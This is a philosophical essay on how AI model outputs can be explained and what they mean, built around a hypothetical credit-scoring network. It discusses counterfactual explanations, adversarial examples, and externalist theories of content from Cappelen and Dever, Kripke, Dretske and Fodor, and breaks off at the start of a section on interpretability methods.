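The *nearest* alternative depends on which quantities the program uses to describe applicants. If it measures straight-line distance in income and debt, the nearest approved applicant has 2.5 more income and 2.5 less debt than Lucie. If it measures straight-line distance in income and disposable income, the nearest has the same income and 5 less debt. Lucie would get different advice in each case, although either change would get her approved.

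The original paper shows how much the choice of distance can matter. Its example is a small network trained on law students' records to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with an average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the program had to find a record that would give an average prediction. Using ordinary distance and holding race fixed, it lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. Using a distance that allowed for how much each input normally varies and favoured changing few of them, it kept the grade average the same and lowered the exam score to 34.

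Some of the program's other answers described people who could not exist. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but one altered record had a value of 0.3. Others had grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The researchers eliminated the fractional races by restricting the value to 0 or 1. The network can process 0.3 like any other number, but they could see that the restriction was necessary because they knew the column recorded race.

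### Reading the inputs and the output

Neither attribution nor counterfactual explanation assigns a meaning to SmartCredit's internal states. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) gives a philosophical account of why such methods can still explain a model's output. He regards a trained model as a mathematical object, distinct from the computers that run it. In his view, an explanation shows how the output depends on the input and how it would have differed if the input had been different.

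One difficulty is that mathematical dependence can run both ways. One can calculate a person's debt from her income and her score, but the score doesn't explain the debt. Buijsman answers that a program has an order of execution. Any computer that runs the model has to take in the input before it can produce the output. This order gives explanation a direction without requiring us to say what any state is about.

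If this is right, not every explanation of a model requires settling what its states mean. An engineer can explain why the toy model returned 10 by saying that its inputs were 30 and 20 and it subtracts one from the other. She doesn't need to know whether the numbers concern loans or football results.

But Lucie can't yet learn anything about her mortgage from such an explanation. Someone has to know what the second column records to turn "the second input was 20" into "you owed 20,000". Suppose the column headed "debt" mistakenly holds people's credit card limits. The calculations would still be correct, but the bank's advice to pay off 5,000 would be wrong, because Lucie could pay it off without changing her limit. Attribution and counterfactual methods therefore depend on an interpretation of the inputs. A bank can usually supply one easily, because its staff know how they fill in the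 columns.

Inputs are harder to interpret when they have no helpful labels. The image classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves received only pixel brightness. LIME, the tool that exposed this reliance, covers patches of a picture, each with the average of its surroundings, and records how the output changes. This can establish that the patches behind the animal mattered. A person then looks at the patches and sees snow, but "snow", "a white background" and "low contrast" might all fit them, and each description would imply a different output for a wolf on a sandy beach.

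The output also has to be interpreted, though only minimally. To tell Lucie what would have got her the mortgage, the bank has to know that it approves people at a score of 15, but not that a score of 10 means *high risk*. This limits what she can conclude. If moving a debt into her brother's name would have raised her score to 15, it would be true that doing so would have got her the mortgage, but she might be as risky a borrower as before. Someone who wants to know whether the model treats her fairly, or what considerations its decision was based on, needs more than this minimal interpretation.

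*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) similarly argues that Shapley values don't match what people expect from an explanation and are useful only in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. This is a fair criticism of attributions given on their own. "Income: −10" means that the score falls by 10, on average, when Lucie's income replaces someone else's, though it looks like a consideration that weighed against her.

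### Alfred's calculator and hammer

In a dialogue near the beginning of Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible*, an imaginary engineer named Alfred goes further and drops the meaning of the output too. Alfred builds AI systems and thinks philosophers have nothing useful to tell him. He is a caricature of AI researchers Cappelen and Dever had met, who treated their questions as lunchtime entertainment.

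Alfred admits that engineers say things like "550 means that Lucie is a high risk", but he regards this as loose talk. In his view, the number is the end product of millions of calculations, and the bank should pay attention to it because the software is reliable. His opponent, a philosopher, replies that a smartphone program examined a mole on his back and reported that it was probably malignant, and his doctor then removed it. He asks why the doctor operated if the program had told the doctor nothing. Alfred answers that it was the doctor who said the mole was probably malignant. When the philosopher points out that the program had printed almost the same words, Alfred decides that the programmer was speaking through it, as she does when she writes code that prints a greeting.

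Letting the programmer's intentions settle what a model's states mean makes the meaning depend too much on her whims. One philosopher imagines StopSignDetector, a neural network for cars that switches on a red light when it receives a picture of a stop sign. If the programmer decided that the light should announce giraffes and changed nothing else, it would be odd to say that she now had a very bad giraffe detector.

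So Alfred gives up looking for a speaker and compares his systems to a pocket calculator. Someone who enters 58 + 67 and sees 125 can rely on the answer without wondering what anybody meant by it. The philosopher doesn't think this comparison helps Alfred. The parts of a calculator's program represent numbers and operations on them, so it seems natural to say that the display means that 58 plus 67 is 125. Anyone who calls the calculator a tool for getting mathematical results also seems to be saying already what those results are about.

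Alfred next compares his systems to a hammer, which is useful for driving in nails but has no content. The philosopher replies that people consult a mole detector or a credit score to learn something, which isn't why they use a hammer. Alfred answers that his systems are more like hammers than they look. He wants the beep of a pedestrian detector to make the driver swerve, and doesn't care what the driver learns from it. In a self-driving car the same signal would go straight to the steering.

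The answer works for the self-driving car, but not for the bank or the doctor. A hammer blow doesn't have to be weighed against anything, but a doctor may have to weigh the program's reading of 73 per cent against a reassuring laboratory result. To do that, she has to know what the reading bears on and how strongly. Alfred's idea that a signal simply pushes people into the right action doesn't account for this. The dialogue ends in a truce. Alfred accepts that talk of content is no more dispensable for AI systems than for people, since people could also be treated as obstacles to steer around. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that they have not refuted him.

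### Treating the output as evidence

The book ends by returning to Alfred's position and giving it a better formulation, which it calls the "No-Content-Just-Evidence" view. Once StopSignDetector has been thoroughly trained, we can take its light as evidence of a stop sign without supposing that the light has any content. This view allows for weighing evidence, which the hammer comparison left out. A doctor can weigh a rash against a blood test, although neither is a statement.

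The view also allows an explanation of the bank's decision. The bank could tell Lucie that it refused her because she scored 550 and a large share of past borrowers with that score had failed to repay. This is a reason explanation, but the reason belongs to the bank's staff, not to SmartCredit. If Lucie asks how she came to score 550, the bank can add a counterfactual. It can give both explanations without saying what the 550 means or what SmartCredit took into account.

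Cappelen and Dever reply that the view assumes, without justification, that StopSignDetector detects stop signs. All we know is that training left the network responding to *some* property of the pictures, which they call S. S is probably an enormously complicated relation among pixel values that no human could grasp. Most of the stop-sign pictures in the training set had S and most of the others did not, but we need a reason to expect the next stop sign to have it. Two networks with the same training data can disagree about new pictures, so they must be tracking different properties, and at most one of these can be the property of being a stop sign.

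Boge and Mosig describe a similar gap in *Put it to the Test*. They distinguish how a model works from what it has learned, and StopSignDetector's engineers may know the first completely without knowing the second.

People usually trust such a network because its makers have tested it on pictures kept out of the training set. Cappelen and Dever don't discuss this practice, and it weakens their argument. If the light is right for 9,900 of 10,000 new photographs, chosen at random from the kind the car will meet, we have good statistical reason to expect it to be right for most of the next thousand, whatever S may be. If the network had merely relied on a coincidence in the training pictures, it would have failed the test. The test doesn't justify confidence under different conditions, such as snow on the sign, a new camera, or somebody trying to fool the car.

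### Adversarial examples and the property S

Cappelen and Dever rely on the last of these. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change a network's output. A few strips of tape on a stop sign, or pixel changes invisible to the human eye, may be enough to keep the light off. Calling this a misclassification would presuppose that the light has content, so on the evidence-only view the altered picture shows only that the network was tracking S, and that S and stop signs don't always occur together.

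Experiments give a clearer idea of what S might be. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to each picture. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the correct label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]>0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an opponent has made the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

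$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\,\inf_{\delta}\;y\cdot f(x+\delta)\,\bigr]>0$$

Some features might be useful without being robust. They would help a network recognise ordinary pictures, but an attacker could reverse them with changes too small for people to notice. Training for accuracy does not penalise the use of such features.

To find out whether they exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked entirely mislabelled. They took small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, chose a new class at random for each photograph, and changed its pixels very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to the new class. They then labelled the picture with that class, so a photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

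If the tiny changes had been meaningless noise, the new network should have done no better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. It got 63 per cent right, compared with 95 per cent for a normally trained network. In a harder version, each class had one fixed wrong label, so every dog, for instance, was labelled a cat. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call ordinary dogs cats, but the network trained on this version still got 44 per cent right.

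These results count against one part of Cappelen and Dever's reply, which describes the match between S and the target as a "coincidental convergence" on the training cases. The invisible patterns in this experiment also predicted the right class in new photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also concludes that the features responsible are not just accidents of a particular training set. It reports that people guessing which labels a computer would give to adversarial pictures did better than chance on most of them, so S may not always be as alien as the book suggests.

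The other part of the reply still holds, because a pattern can be a reliable sign in ordinary conditions and worthless against an opponent. A watermark is good evidence that a banknote is genuine until forgers learn to copy it, and a shopkeeper who knows this will still check for watermarks. Someone who holds the evidence-only view can say the same of StopSignDetector, as long as they state the conditions under which the light is good evidence.

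*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a rival explanation of adversarial examples. Superposition, a term taken from earlier work, means that a network represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping patterns of activation. If most features are absent from most pictures, the overlap rarely matters. But an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, and their small effects on a target feature add up until the network responds as if that feature were in the picture.

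Gorton and Lewis first tested this in toy networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 units. When they increased superposition by making the features rarer in the data, the networks generally became easier to fool. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. They then studied ResNet18, a real image classifier. No one can measure superposition in it directly, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many rarely active components. The autoencoder reconstructed the activations better in versions of ResNet18 that resisted attacks, as expected if those versions had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition in ResNet18, so the evidence that it *causes* the weakness comes only from the toy networks. ResNet18 is also far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the experiment doesn't show whether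 those models still depend on fragile patterns.

The two explanations have different consequences for S. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the attacker adds a real pattern that normally accompanies the other class, and the network responds to it as it always does. If Gorton and Lewis are right, the network may have a good stop-sign feature that the attack activates or suppresses by interference. In that case, we can say the network has mistaken something else for a stop sign only if the feature stands for stop signs and not for S. This kind of claim is easy to justify in the toy networks, because the experimenters chose the features and know which one was absent. In StopSignDetector, someone would first have to show what the feature stands for.

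### Would a theory of reliability be a theory of content?

Cappelen and Dever end their reply by conjecturing that a satisfactory theory of when a system's outputs are reliable evidence, and what they are evidence of, would come very close to being a theory of content, so the two approaches would merge.

This is partly right, because a detector is always reliable with respect to something in particular. StopSignDetector's light correlates with stop signs, with S, with red octagons and with places where cars slow down. A person who calls it a reliable *stop-sign* detector has chosen one of these. To show that the light means *stop sign*, a theory of content has to justify the same choice.

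But a theory of evidence doesn't have to pick only one. A state can carry information about many things at once, and an output can be evidence of many things. The light's content has to be more definite, but the light can be strong evidence of S, good evidence of a stop sign and weaker evidence of a crossroads, and a user attends to whichever of these she cares about.

Evidence and content also differ when there are errors, as information and content did in the case of the prism glasses. Suppose a technician crosses two wires, so that StopSignDetector's light is on except when there is a stop sign ahead. The light provides evidence as good as before for anyone who knows about the wires, but if its content is still that there is a stop sign, it is now wrong almost every time.

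Getting from evidence to content requires a standard of correctness. The obvious sources are the purpose for which people built the detector, the labels they used to train it, and the way drivers respond to the light. Externalists appeal to outside facts like these, so a theory of evidence that included them would begin to look like a theory of content. The conjecture is plausible for this richer theory, but a bank that only wants to predict defaults can do without a standard of correctness. It needs to know how often people with a score of 550 fail to repay, and whether that rate still holds for current applicants. Evidence can mislead the bank but can't be false, so the bank does need the standard once Lucie complains that the score is wrong about *her*.

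## What makes a state mean one thing and not another, and can that explain an output?

Lucie can complain that her score is wrong only if something makes the 550 an assessment of her credit risk. Cappelen and Dever argue that AI researchers tend to make the mistake of looking for that something inside the machine. Their first example is a program in which looking inside seems to work.

The program is a few lines of hand-written code that test whether a number is prime. Given 5009, it divides by every whole number from 2 to 5008, gets a remainder each time, and prints "5009 is a prime number". A prime number is one with no such divisor, so the steps seem to explain why the output is about being prime. Nobody can explain SmartCredit's output this way, because its multiplications and additions have no evident connection to credit. Some people conclude that such a network has no content. Others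 suppose that it represents a property too complicated for any human to grasp, or hope that better tools will extract familiar contents from the computation. Cappelen and Dever think all of them wrongly assume that the details of the computation determine content.

They compare this approach to studying the atoms in dollar bills, krone coins and gold doubloons to find out what makes them valuable. Studying the molecules, the threads in the paper or the ridges on the coins would not help either, because the value of money depends on how people use it. They think the meaning of a network's output similarly depends on the network's environment and the people around it.

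Even the prime-number program fits this picture better than it first seems to. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge in a footnote that their account of it assumes that a symbol in the code stands for division. The printed sentence also depends on English for its meaning. If the programmer had had the same calculation end by printing "5009 is a bad risk", those words would not have meant that 5009 is prime.

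Externalists developed their view for people, whose brains are also networks too complicated to read. Suppose one woman grows up surrounded by water and another by a different clear liquid. Even if their brains were organised in exactly the same way, the first would have beliefs about water and the second about the other liquid. But theories designed for people often rely on facts that hold only of people or animals. For example, an externalist might say that Jones sees a snake, and not just a thin shape with patches of black, red and yellow, because his ancestors survived partly by recognising snakes. SmartCredit has no ancestors, so this explanation can't apply to it. Cappelen and Dever therefore want to remove the specifically human features from existing theories while keeping enough detail to be informative. A theory that said only that content depends on some relation to the environment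 would be true of SmartCredit but useless.

### From the assessors' labels to Lucie's score

They adapt a theory from Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) to explain how the score can be about being a high risk. In Kripke's example, parents name their baby Richard Feynman and talk about him to their friends, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who picks it up years later can use it to talk about Feynman, even if all she knows is that he is a famous physicist, because the chain of speakers leads back to him. The theory requires an event that attaches the name to something, a chain of people who each intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and someone who uses it now.

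SmartCredit has never named or pointed at anything, and it has no intentions about how to use words. Cappelen and Dever look for something in its history that could do the same job, and find it in the training:

1. People go through old cases and label each applicant "high risk" or "low risk".
2. Training brings the network's outputs closer to these labels, as measured by a scoring function.
3. After some indefinite number of rounds, the outputs express the property that people used the labels to mark.
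4. When the network later processes Lucie's file, its output expresses the same property.

This account doesn't assign a meaning to any activation inside the network, and it doesn't yet explain why the 550 is about Lucie. To explain that, Cappelen and Dever turn to Gareth Evans, who held that a body of information is about its dominant source. Most of the information in the file comes from Lucie, so the score is about her even if a clerk has copied in another customer's missed payment. The output also has to mean that Lucie is a high risk, not merely mention her and the property. They suggest that a state does this because its function is to produce judgements that guide actions such as the bank's refusal.

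The chain is only as definite as the property at its beginning. In one of the book's examples, a programmer called Pat labels past borrowers by whether they defaulted, but mislabels three of them. If SmartCredit's output expresses whatever the cases labelled "high risk" actually have in common, it expresses something odd, such as being a high risk *or* one of those three people. If it expresses what Pat meant to mark, the mistakes don't matter. Pat might also invent applicants to get more training data. There is no fact about whether an invented person would have repaid, so the invented high risks have in common only that Pat thinks of them as high risks.

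The scoring function can matter too. Suppose SmartCredit gives each applicant a probability of being a high risk. Let $L_i$ be this probability for applicant $i$, and let $A_i$ be 1 if the label says "high risk" and 0 if it says "low risk". Two common ways to score the network on $n$ applicants are

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i(L_i-A_i)^2$$

$$\text{log loss}=-\frac1n\sum_i\bigl[A_i\log L_i+(1-A_i)\log(1-L_i)\bigr]$$

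Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss, but log loss penalizes extreme errors much more. If the network gives someone who really is high risk a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the Brier penalty for that person rises by less than 2 per cent, from 0.980 to 0.998. The log loss, using base 10 logarithms, rises by half, from 2 to 3.

Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators. One version of their theory matches outputs to the simplest property that gets a good Brier score, and another to the simplest property that gets a good log loss. In their example, the output means *high risk* under the Brier version and *bitcoin speculator or high risk* under the log-loss version, so the theory needs some basis for choosing between them.

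### Choosing the theory that gives us the most knowledge

Cappelen and Dever decide what a state means using a principle they adapt from Timothy Williamson. In Williamson's example, a man called Alex believes he can read people's characters from their faces. He looks at Bea and says that she is honest, brave and generous (the original uses letters for the qualities). Bea is none of these things, but a woman in New Zealand called Ceres is all three. The principle has to settle whether Alex's "she" refers to Bea or Ceres.

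Alex obviously means Bea. But if we should interpret people so as to make as many of their beliefs true as possible, he means Ceres, because he would then have three true beliefs about her and only one false one, that she is standing in front of him. Williamson's explanation is that we should maximise the speaker's *knowledge* instead. Alex knows nothing about Ceres, since he is right about her only by luck, but he knows that Bea is in front of him because he can see her. Seeing Bea also connects him to her causally. Williamson takes this to explain why externalism is true, because the causal connections that fix what we talk about are the ones through which we can come to know about it.

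Cappelen and Dever say we should instead choose the theory of content that gives the most knowledge to the *interpreter*, because we attribute contents to AI systems in order to learn things from them. This also gives the right result for Alex. Someone who takes him to be talking about Bea can learn from him where she is, but nobody could learn anything about Ceres from what he says.

For SmartCredit, the result depends on how the bank uses the output. Suppose the bank never lends to bitcoin speculators, so it needs advice only about other people. Then *high risk* is the better reading, because it gives the bank a good reason to refuse Lucie, and *bitcoin speculator or high risk* does not. If the bank does lend to speculators, the second reading has an advantage, because when SmartCredit wrongly flags a speculator called Simon, the bank still learns something true about him.

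So the bank could change what its scores mean by changing its lending policy, without any change to the network. That is awkward for philosophers who found it odd that a programmer could turn a stop-sign detector into a giraffe detector by changing her mind. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a lending policy is a social practice, not a private whim. Even so, a policy the bank adopts this week can hardly help explain why the network produced a particular score last week.

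The principle also gives no way to compare different kinds of knowledge. In another of their examples, a system forecasts the American economy but comes to rely mainly on data from California, where its forecasts are also more accurate. They say that whether "the economy" now means California's economy depends on whether we care more about precise or general knowledge. The bank has a similar choice. SmartCredit's scores may predict the old assessors' verdicts very well and predict who is a risk fairly well. The bank would make fewer errors if it read the scores as predictions of the verdicts, but it has little use for knowing what the assessors would have said.

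### When is the score a mistake?

Suppose Lucie is in fact a low risk, and got 550 only because SmartCredit has reproduced the old assessors' prejudice against people with new jobs. Whether the 550 is a mistake depends on what it means, and rival theories of content differ on how to determine that.

Some theories combine information with function. Fred Dretske holds that a state represents what it has acquired the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan looks at the parts of a system that use a representation and asks what has to be true for them to perform their function. Nicholas Shea asks which relations between internal states and the world explain how a system succeeds at the tasks that evolution or learning has shaped it to perform. These theories can allow for error because a thing can fail to perform its function, as a heart does when it stops pumping.

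Lucie's file may put SmartCredit into a state it has never been in before. A theory that appeals to history can still give that state a meaning, because particular functions can follow from general ones. A photocopier has the function of reproducing whatever page someone puts in it, so when someone puts in a page that has never been copied before, its function is to reproduce that page.

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this approach to language models. On their account, an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying this information helped the system. The information can be indirect. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it, much as most of us know about quarks only from books. To show that training selects such states, they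 rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model's answers more helpful and accurate. Accuracy depends on how things are in the world, so this training preserves states that track the world. They suggest more tentatively that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough. For instance, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the position of the pieces. On their account, adding a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to be about the world, because what matters is why training preserved the state.

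SmartCredit's training rewarded agreement with the assessors' labels. If the score's function comes only from that training, its function is to match the assessors, and Lucie's 550 isn't a mistake, since they would have marked her down too. The 550 is a mistake if the function comes from the bank's purpose in having the network built, which was to find out who is a risk. Cappelen and Dever face the same choice when they appeal to function in their own theory. They list the designers' intentions, some equivalent of survival for the AI system, and the goals of the people and the system taken together, without choosing one. Fine-tuning for accuracy raises a similar question whenever human raters judge the answers, because it rewards what the raters accept, which is usually, but not always, what is true.

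On other theories, the right interpretation is the one that makes the best overall sense of a system. Donald Davidson proposed maximising the true beliefs we attribute to a speaker, the rule that goes wrong with Alex and Ceres. David Lewis, who invented the puzzle about Karl, wanted the beliefs and desires that would make Karl's behaviour reasonable given the evidence he has had. An interpreter of SmartCredit would consider its scores for all applicants together. A single score that didn't fit the pattern would count as a mistake, but the treatment of people with new jobs is part of the pattern. Davidson's rule gives a reason to read the score as a prediction of what the assessors would say, since this makes Lucie's 550 correct along with all the others like it. On Lewis's approach the score could still be an error, because anyone who had learned about credit only from those assessors could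 reasonably believe that new employees are bad risks.

The training data alone isn't enough to make the 550 wrong under any of these theories. Each also requires something else, such as the bank's purpose, what the assessors meant by their labels, or a decision to interpret SmartCredit as having beliefs about borrowers.

Cappelen and Dever tell a story in which the standard of correctness changes when a network is retrained. A programmer trains a network to predict which borrowers will default. She then notices that some errors cost the bank more than others, so she retrains the network to minimise the money lost. It now makes more errors about who will default, but the bank's profits rise. On their view, the network may have changed from a detector of defaults into a detector of *costly* defaults, in which case it isn't making more mistakes.

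This would also change what counts as a good reason for an output. The size of a loan is obviously relevant to how much a default would cost, but less obviously to whether the borrower will default. If Lucie's bank told her that she was likely to default when the score meant that a default would be expensive, it would be justifying something the output did not mean. At the end of the story, the programmer rewards the network whenever the bank as a whole does well, and no longer knows what the network is tracking. Cappelen and Dever concede that systems with such shifting goals might be fundamentally uninterpretable, and that ignoring them was perhaps "cheating slightly".

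### Does the inside of the network matter?

Cappelen and Dever introduce externalism by saying that a person's internal state "may do some of the work" in fixing content. By the end of the book, they say it is hard to overemphasise that we cannot find an AI system's content by looking at its internal computational structure. The earlier claim leaves room for a network's internal state to help fix its content, but the later one seems to rule this out.

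Externalism supports the claim that internal facts aren't enough to fix meaning, but not the stronger claim that they play no part. Grindrod (2024) makes this point in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, while endorsing their general approach. Grindrod's own theory relies heavily on external facts. It holds that a language model's words can have meaning because the model takes part in existing linguistic practices, even if nothing inside it has content in the way a mind does. This would help if the bank's software printed the words "high risk", but less if it printed only the number 550. Grindrod still thinks we have to pay attention to how language models work, since the way they process text leads many people to doubt that they mean anything.

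The comparison with money also supports the weaker claim. Nobody can work out what a coin is worth from its atoms alone, but a shopkeeper who knows the currency can identify the coin by its size and markings, and so knows its value. Similarly, an engineer who knows how SmartCredit was trained might look inside it to find out which activation, if any, tracks missed payments.

Cappelen and Dever's own theory also needs facts that depend on the network's internal state. Suppose the bank trains two networks on the same labelled files, and one is too small to learn anything, so its scores stay almost random. The labels, the scoring function and the rule for adjusting the weights are the same for both. If these alone determined meaning, the useless network's outputs would also mean *high risk*, and would be wrong very often. To say that its outputs mean nothing, we have to consider what training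 achieved as well as what people did. The versions of the theory that assign the property with the best Brier score or log loss take this into account, because a network's outputs depend on its weights.

In defence of their stronger claim, Cappelen and Dever point out, as Zerilli does, that people can explain one another's decisions without knowing how brains work. They then say that investigating a network's computational structure will never lead to reasons, but that doesn't follow. People can usually ask each other what they had in mind, and they share a way of life that makes the answers easy to understand. Lucie has neither advantage with SmartCredit. We need experiments to find out how much an engineer can learn by looking inside the network.

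### Two identical networks

Externalism has a harder problem with explanation. Suppose a racing stable wants to predict which horses will get injured. Where the bank's files list missed payments and years in the present job, the stable's list missed races and years with the present trainer. By coincidence, all the stable's numbers, including the injury ratings its vets assign, are the same as the bank's. If the stable uses the same initial weights and training program, it will end up with exactly the same network as the bank.

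Now the stable enters the details of a horse whose numbers happen to match Lucie's. Its network produces an activation of 0.83 in the middle and an output of 550, just as the bank's did for Lucie. According to externalists, the bank's 550 is about credit and the stable's is about injuries. The 0.83, if it means anything, might mean *missed payments* in the bank's network and *missed races* in the stable's. Yet these differences in meaning don't affect the output. How, then, can the 0.83 meaning *missed payments* help to explain why Lucie got 550?

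Coins also raise a problem for externalism, the view Cappelen and Dever used them to support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* reports a comparison by Dretske. A quarter is a quarter partly because the United States Mint made it, but a vending machine responds only to features such as size and weight, so a good counterfeit would release the same can of drink. The coin's value seems to have no effect on the machine because it depends on outside facts. The worry is that content likewise has no effect on what brains and networks do.

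*Mental Causation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a test that makes the worry more precise. If someone slips on a banana peel, its slipperiness is causally relevant to the fall but its yellowness is not, since she would have slipped on a green one too. A property is relevant only if the effect would not have happened without it and it doesn't merely accompany another property that produces the effect. The content of the 0.83 may meet the first condition. If that activation had not come to track missed payments, the bank's training would probably have gone differently and Lucie would have had another score. But the content seems to fail the second condition, because the number 0.83 is enough to produce the rest of the calculation whatever it means.

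Jerry Fodor turned this kind of worry into a general argument about psychology. He argued that sciences classify things by their causal powers, meaning what they can bring about, and that a difference in externally fixed content is not a difference in causal powers. So a scientific psychology should not classify mental states by such contents. Egan's *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* describes one of Fodor's illustrations, in which every particle in the universe counts as an H-particle when a certain dime of his is heads up and as a T-particle when it is tails up. Fodor can then change every particle from one kind to the other by turning over his dime, but the categories make no difference to what any particle does, so a physicist would be mad to use them.

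Fodor can't dismiss every property that depends on outside things, since being a planet is one and astronomers use it. Lynne Rudder Baker (1994) explains in *Content and Context* that he therefore added a test. A difference between two causes is a difference in causal power only if its connection with the difference in their effects isn't true by definition. A person who thinks about water drills for water, and her twin who thinks about another liquid drills for that liquid, but this difference in what they do follows from how we describe their thoughts. Fodor would say the same about the networks. Calling the bank's output a *credit verdict* and the stable's an *injury forecast* just repeats that one is about credit and the other about injuries.

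Baker replies with an example about a quiz show. In English, "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, but in another community the same word covers only jadeite. Two physically identical contestants, one in each community, look at identical pieces of nephrite and say "The stone is jade." The English speaker wins and the other contestant loses. The difference in what they believe explains the difference in outcome, and no definition connects having a certain belief with winning a prize.

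The example shows that content can matter to what happens *after* an output. The bank reads 550 as a credit score and refuses a mortgage, while the stable reads it as an injury rating and rests a horse. But both contestants made the same sound, and the difference in what they meant doesn't explain why either of them made it. Lucie wants to know how the 550 came about, so Baker's reply isn't enough for her.

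Fodor's own solution was *narrow* content, a kind of content that physical duplicates must share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to inventing a "narrow value" that a real quarter shares with a perfect fake, and asks whether it would resemble value at all. The two 0.83s might both mean something like "the feature that goes with these inputs and lowers this output", but Lucie could not tell from that whether the problem was a missed payment or a missed race.

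### Can training history explain an output?

Dretske accepted that a state's content doesn't trigger its effects, but argued that it can explain why the state has those effects. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), he distinguishes two kinds of cause with the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the *triggering* cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and the program are *structuring* causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor rather than doing something else.

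A pupil raises her hand to get the teacher's attention. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Dretske's view, her brain state triggers the movement purely through its physical properties. But it came to cause that movement, while she was learning, because it indicated that raising a hand gets attention. Its content therefore helps explain why this state causes this movement.

Training a network seems to be a very clear case of such learning, because we can write down how it works. Suppose an activation *a* feeds directly into the score through a weight *w*. With the squared-error method that the bank used, one round of training changes the weight by

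$$\Delta w=-2\eta\sum_n(\hat y_n-y_n)\,a_n$$

Here $\hat y_n$ is the network's score for old file *n*, $y_n$ is the assessor's score, $a_n$ is the activation for that file, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

Suppose there are only two old files and the network gives both applicants 700. The assessor gave 500 to the applicant who had missed payments and 700 to the one who had not. If the activation is 1 for the applicant who missed payments and 0 for the other, the sum is 200. With η = 0.1, the weight falls by 40, so an activation of 1 now contributes 40 points less to a score than before. If the activation had instead been 1 for the reliable payer and 0 for the other, the sum would have been zero and the weight would not have changed. The activation came to lower scores because it occurred with missed payments and the assessors marked those people down.

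The racing stable may seem to undermine this reply too. Its model was trained on missed races instead of missed payments, but the calculations and the resulting weights were the same. *Individualism, Causal Powers, Explanation*, by the philosopher Robert Wilson, reports Stephen Stich's principle that history and environment matter to behaviour only insofar as they influence a system's internal physical states. That principle would apply here, because the training program had access only to numbers and would have made the same changes to the weights whether those numbers recorded payments or races.

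But Stich's principle allows history to matter through its influence on internal states, which is the kind of influence Dretske needs. Identical results can have different causes. If a lamp post dents one car and a shopping trolley leaves an identical dent in another, the lamp post still explains the dent it made. At the bank, people missed payments, clerks recorded this, assessors marked them down, and the training program changed the weight. Races and horses played no part in this. The identical networks show that content isn't a triggering cause, which Dretske had already granted, but they don't rule out that the facts about missed payments helped shape the bank's network.

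Figdor's *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) summarises the common objection that Dretske explained why a *type* of state causes a type of movement, not how content contributes on each particular occasion, which is what people wanted to know. Figdor thinks an extension of Dretske's view can deal with this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the structuring is over by the time the person acts. Both points apply to SmartCredit, whose weights had stopped changing before Lucie applied.

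They are less damaging for Lucie than for a theory of the mind. She can explain her own score by combining both kinds of cause. The entry in her file triggered the activation, and the activation lowered her score because it had occurred with missed payments in training. This explanation works even if a clerk confused her with another customer and she had missed no payment, because the network still went into the state that training had connected with missed payments and lower scores. She learns more from this than from "the value was 0.83", including what to dispute.

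The reply explains less when the facts that shaped the weights differ from the facts that fix the content. If people who missed payments also tended to live in certain streets, the sum in the formula would have been the same whichever of the two the activation was tracking. Training history then explains why the activation lowers scores, but not why we should say it means *missed payments*. Some networks also have the wrong kind of history. Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. If electrical noise happened to write SmartCredit's weights onto an empty disk, the resulting network would also give Lucie 550, and an engineer could still trace the calculation or find a counterfactual. But Dretske's explanation would not apply, because no missed payments would have helped to shape the network.

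Dretske's reply works best with theories like his own or Coelho Mollo and Millière's, on which a state means what it does because training selected it for carrying certain information. On these theories, the facts that fix a state's content also helped to cause the model's weights. The reply fits Cappelen and Dever's theory only in part. The assessors' labels helped to shape SmartCredit, but Cappelen and Dever's principle of maximising the interpreter's knowledge also allows the score's meaning to depend on the bank's later uses of it, which played no part in shaping the model.

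This may not matter for the score of 550, because what the score means doesn't have to help produce it. Lucie and the bank need to know that the score is about credit so that they know what they are arguing about. It matters much more for the reasons behind the score. "You got 550 because the network represented you as having missed a payment" is a claim about what produced the score, and nothing the bank decided after training can make it true.

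## How much of a state's meaning can be found by looking inside the network?

To check whether SmartCredit represented Lucie as having missed a payment, an engineer has to connect some state inside the network with missed payments. Cappelen and Dever think studying the computation can't reveal what a state represents. Interpretability researchers nevertheless often say what a state represents, and they reach these conclusions in three main ways. In each, the network provides only numbers, and a person or a second model describes what they represent.

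### How researchers get to "this state represents X"

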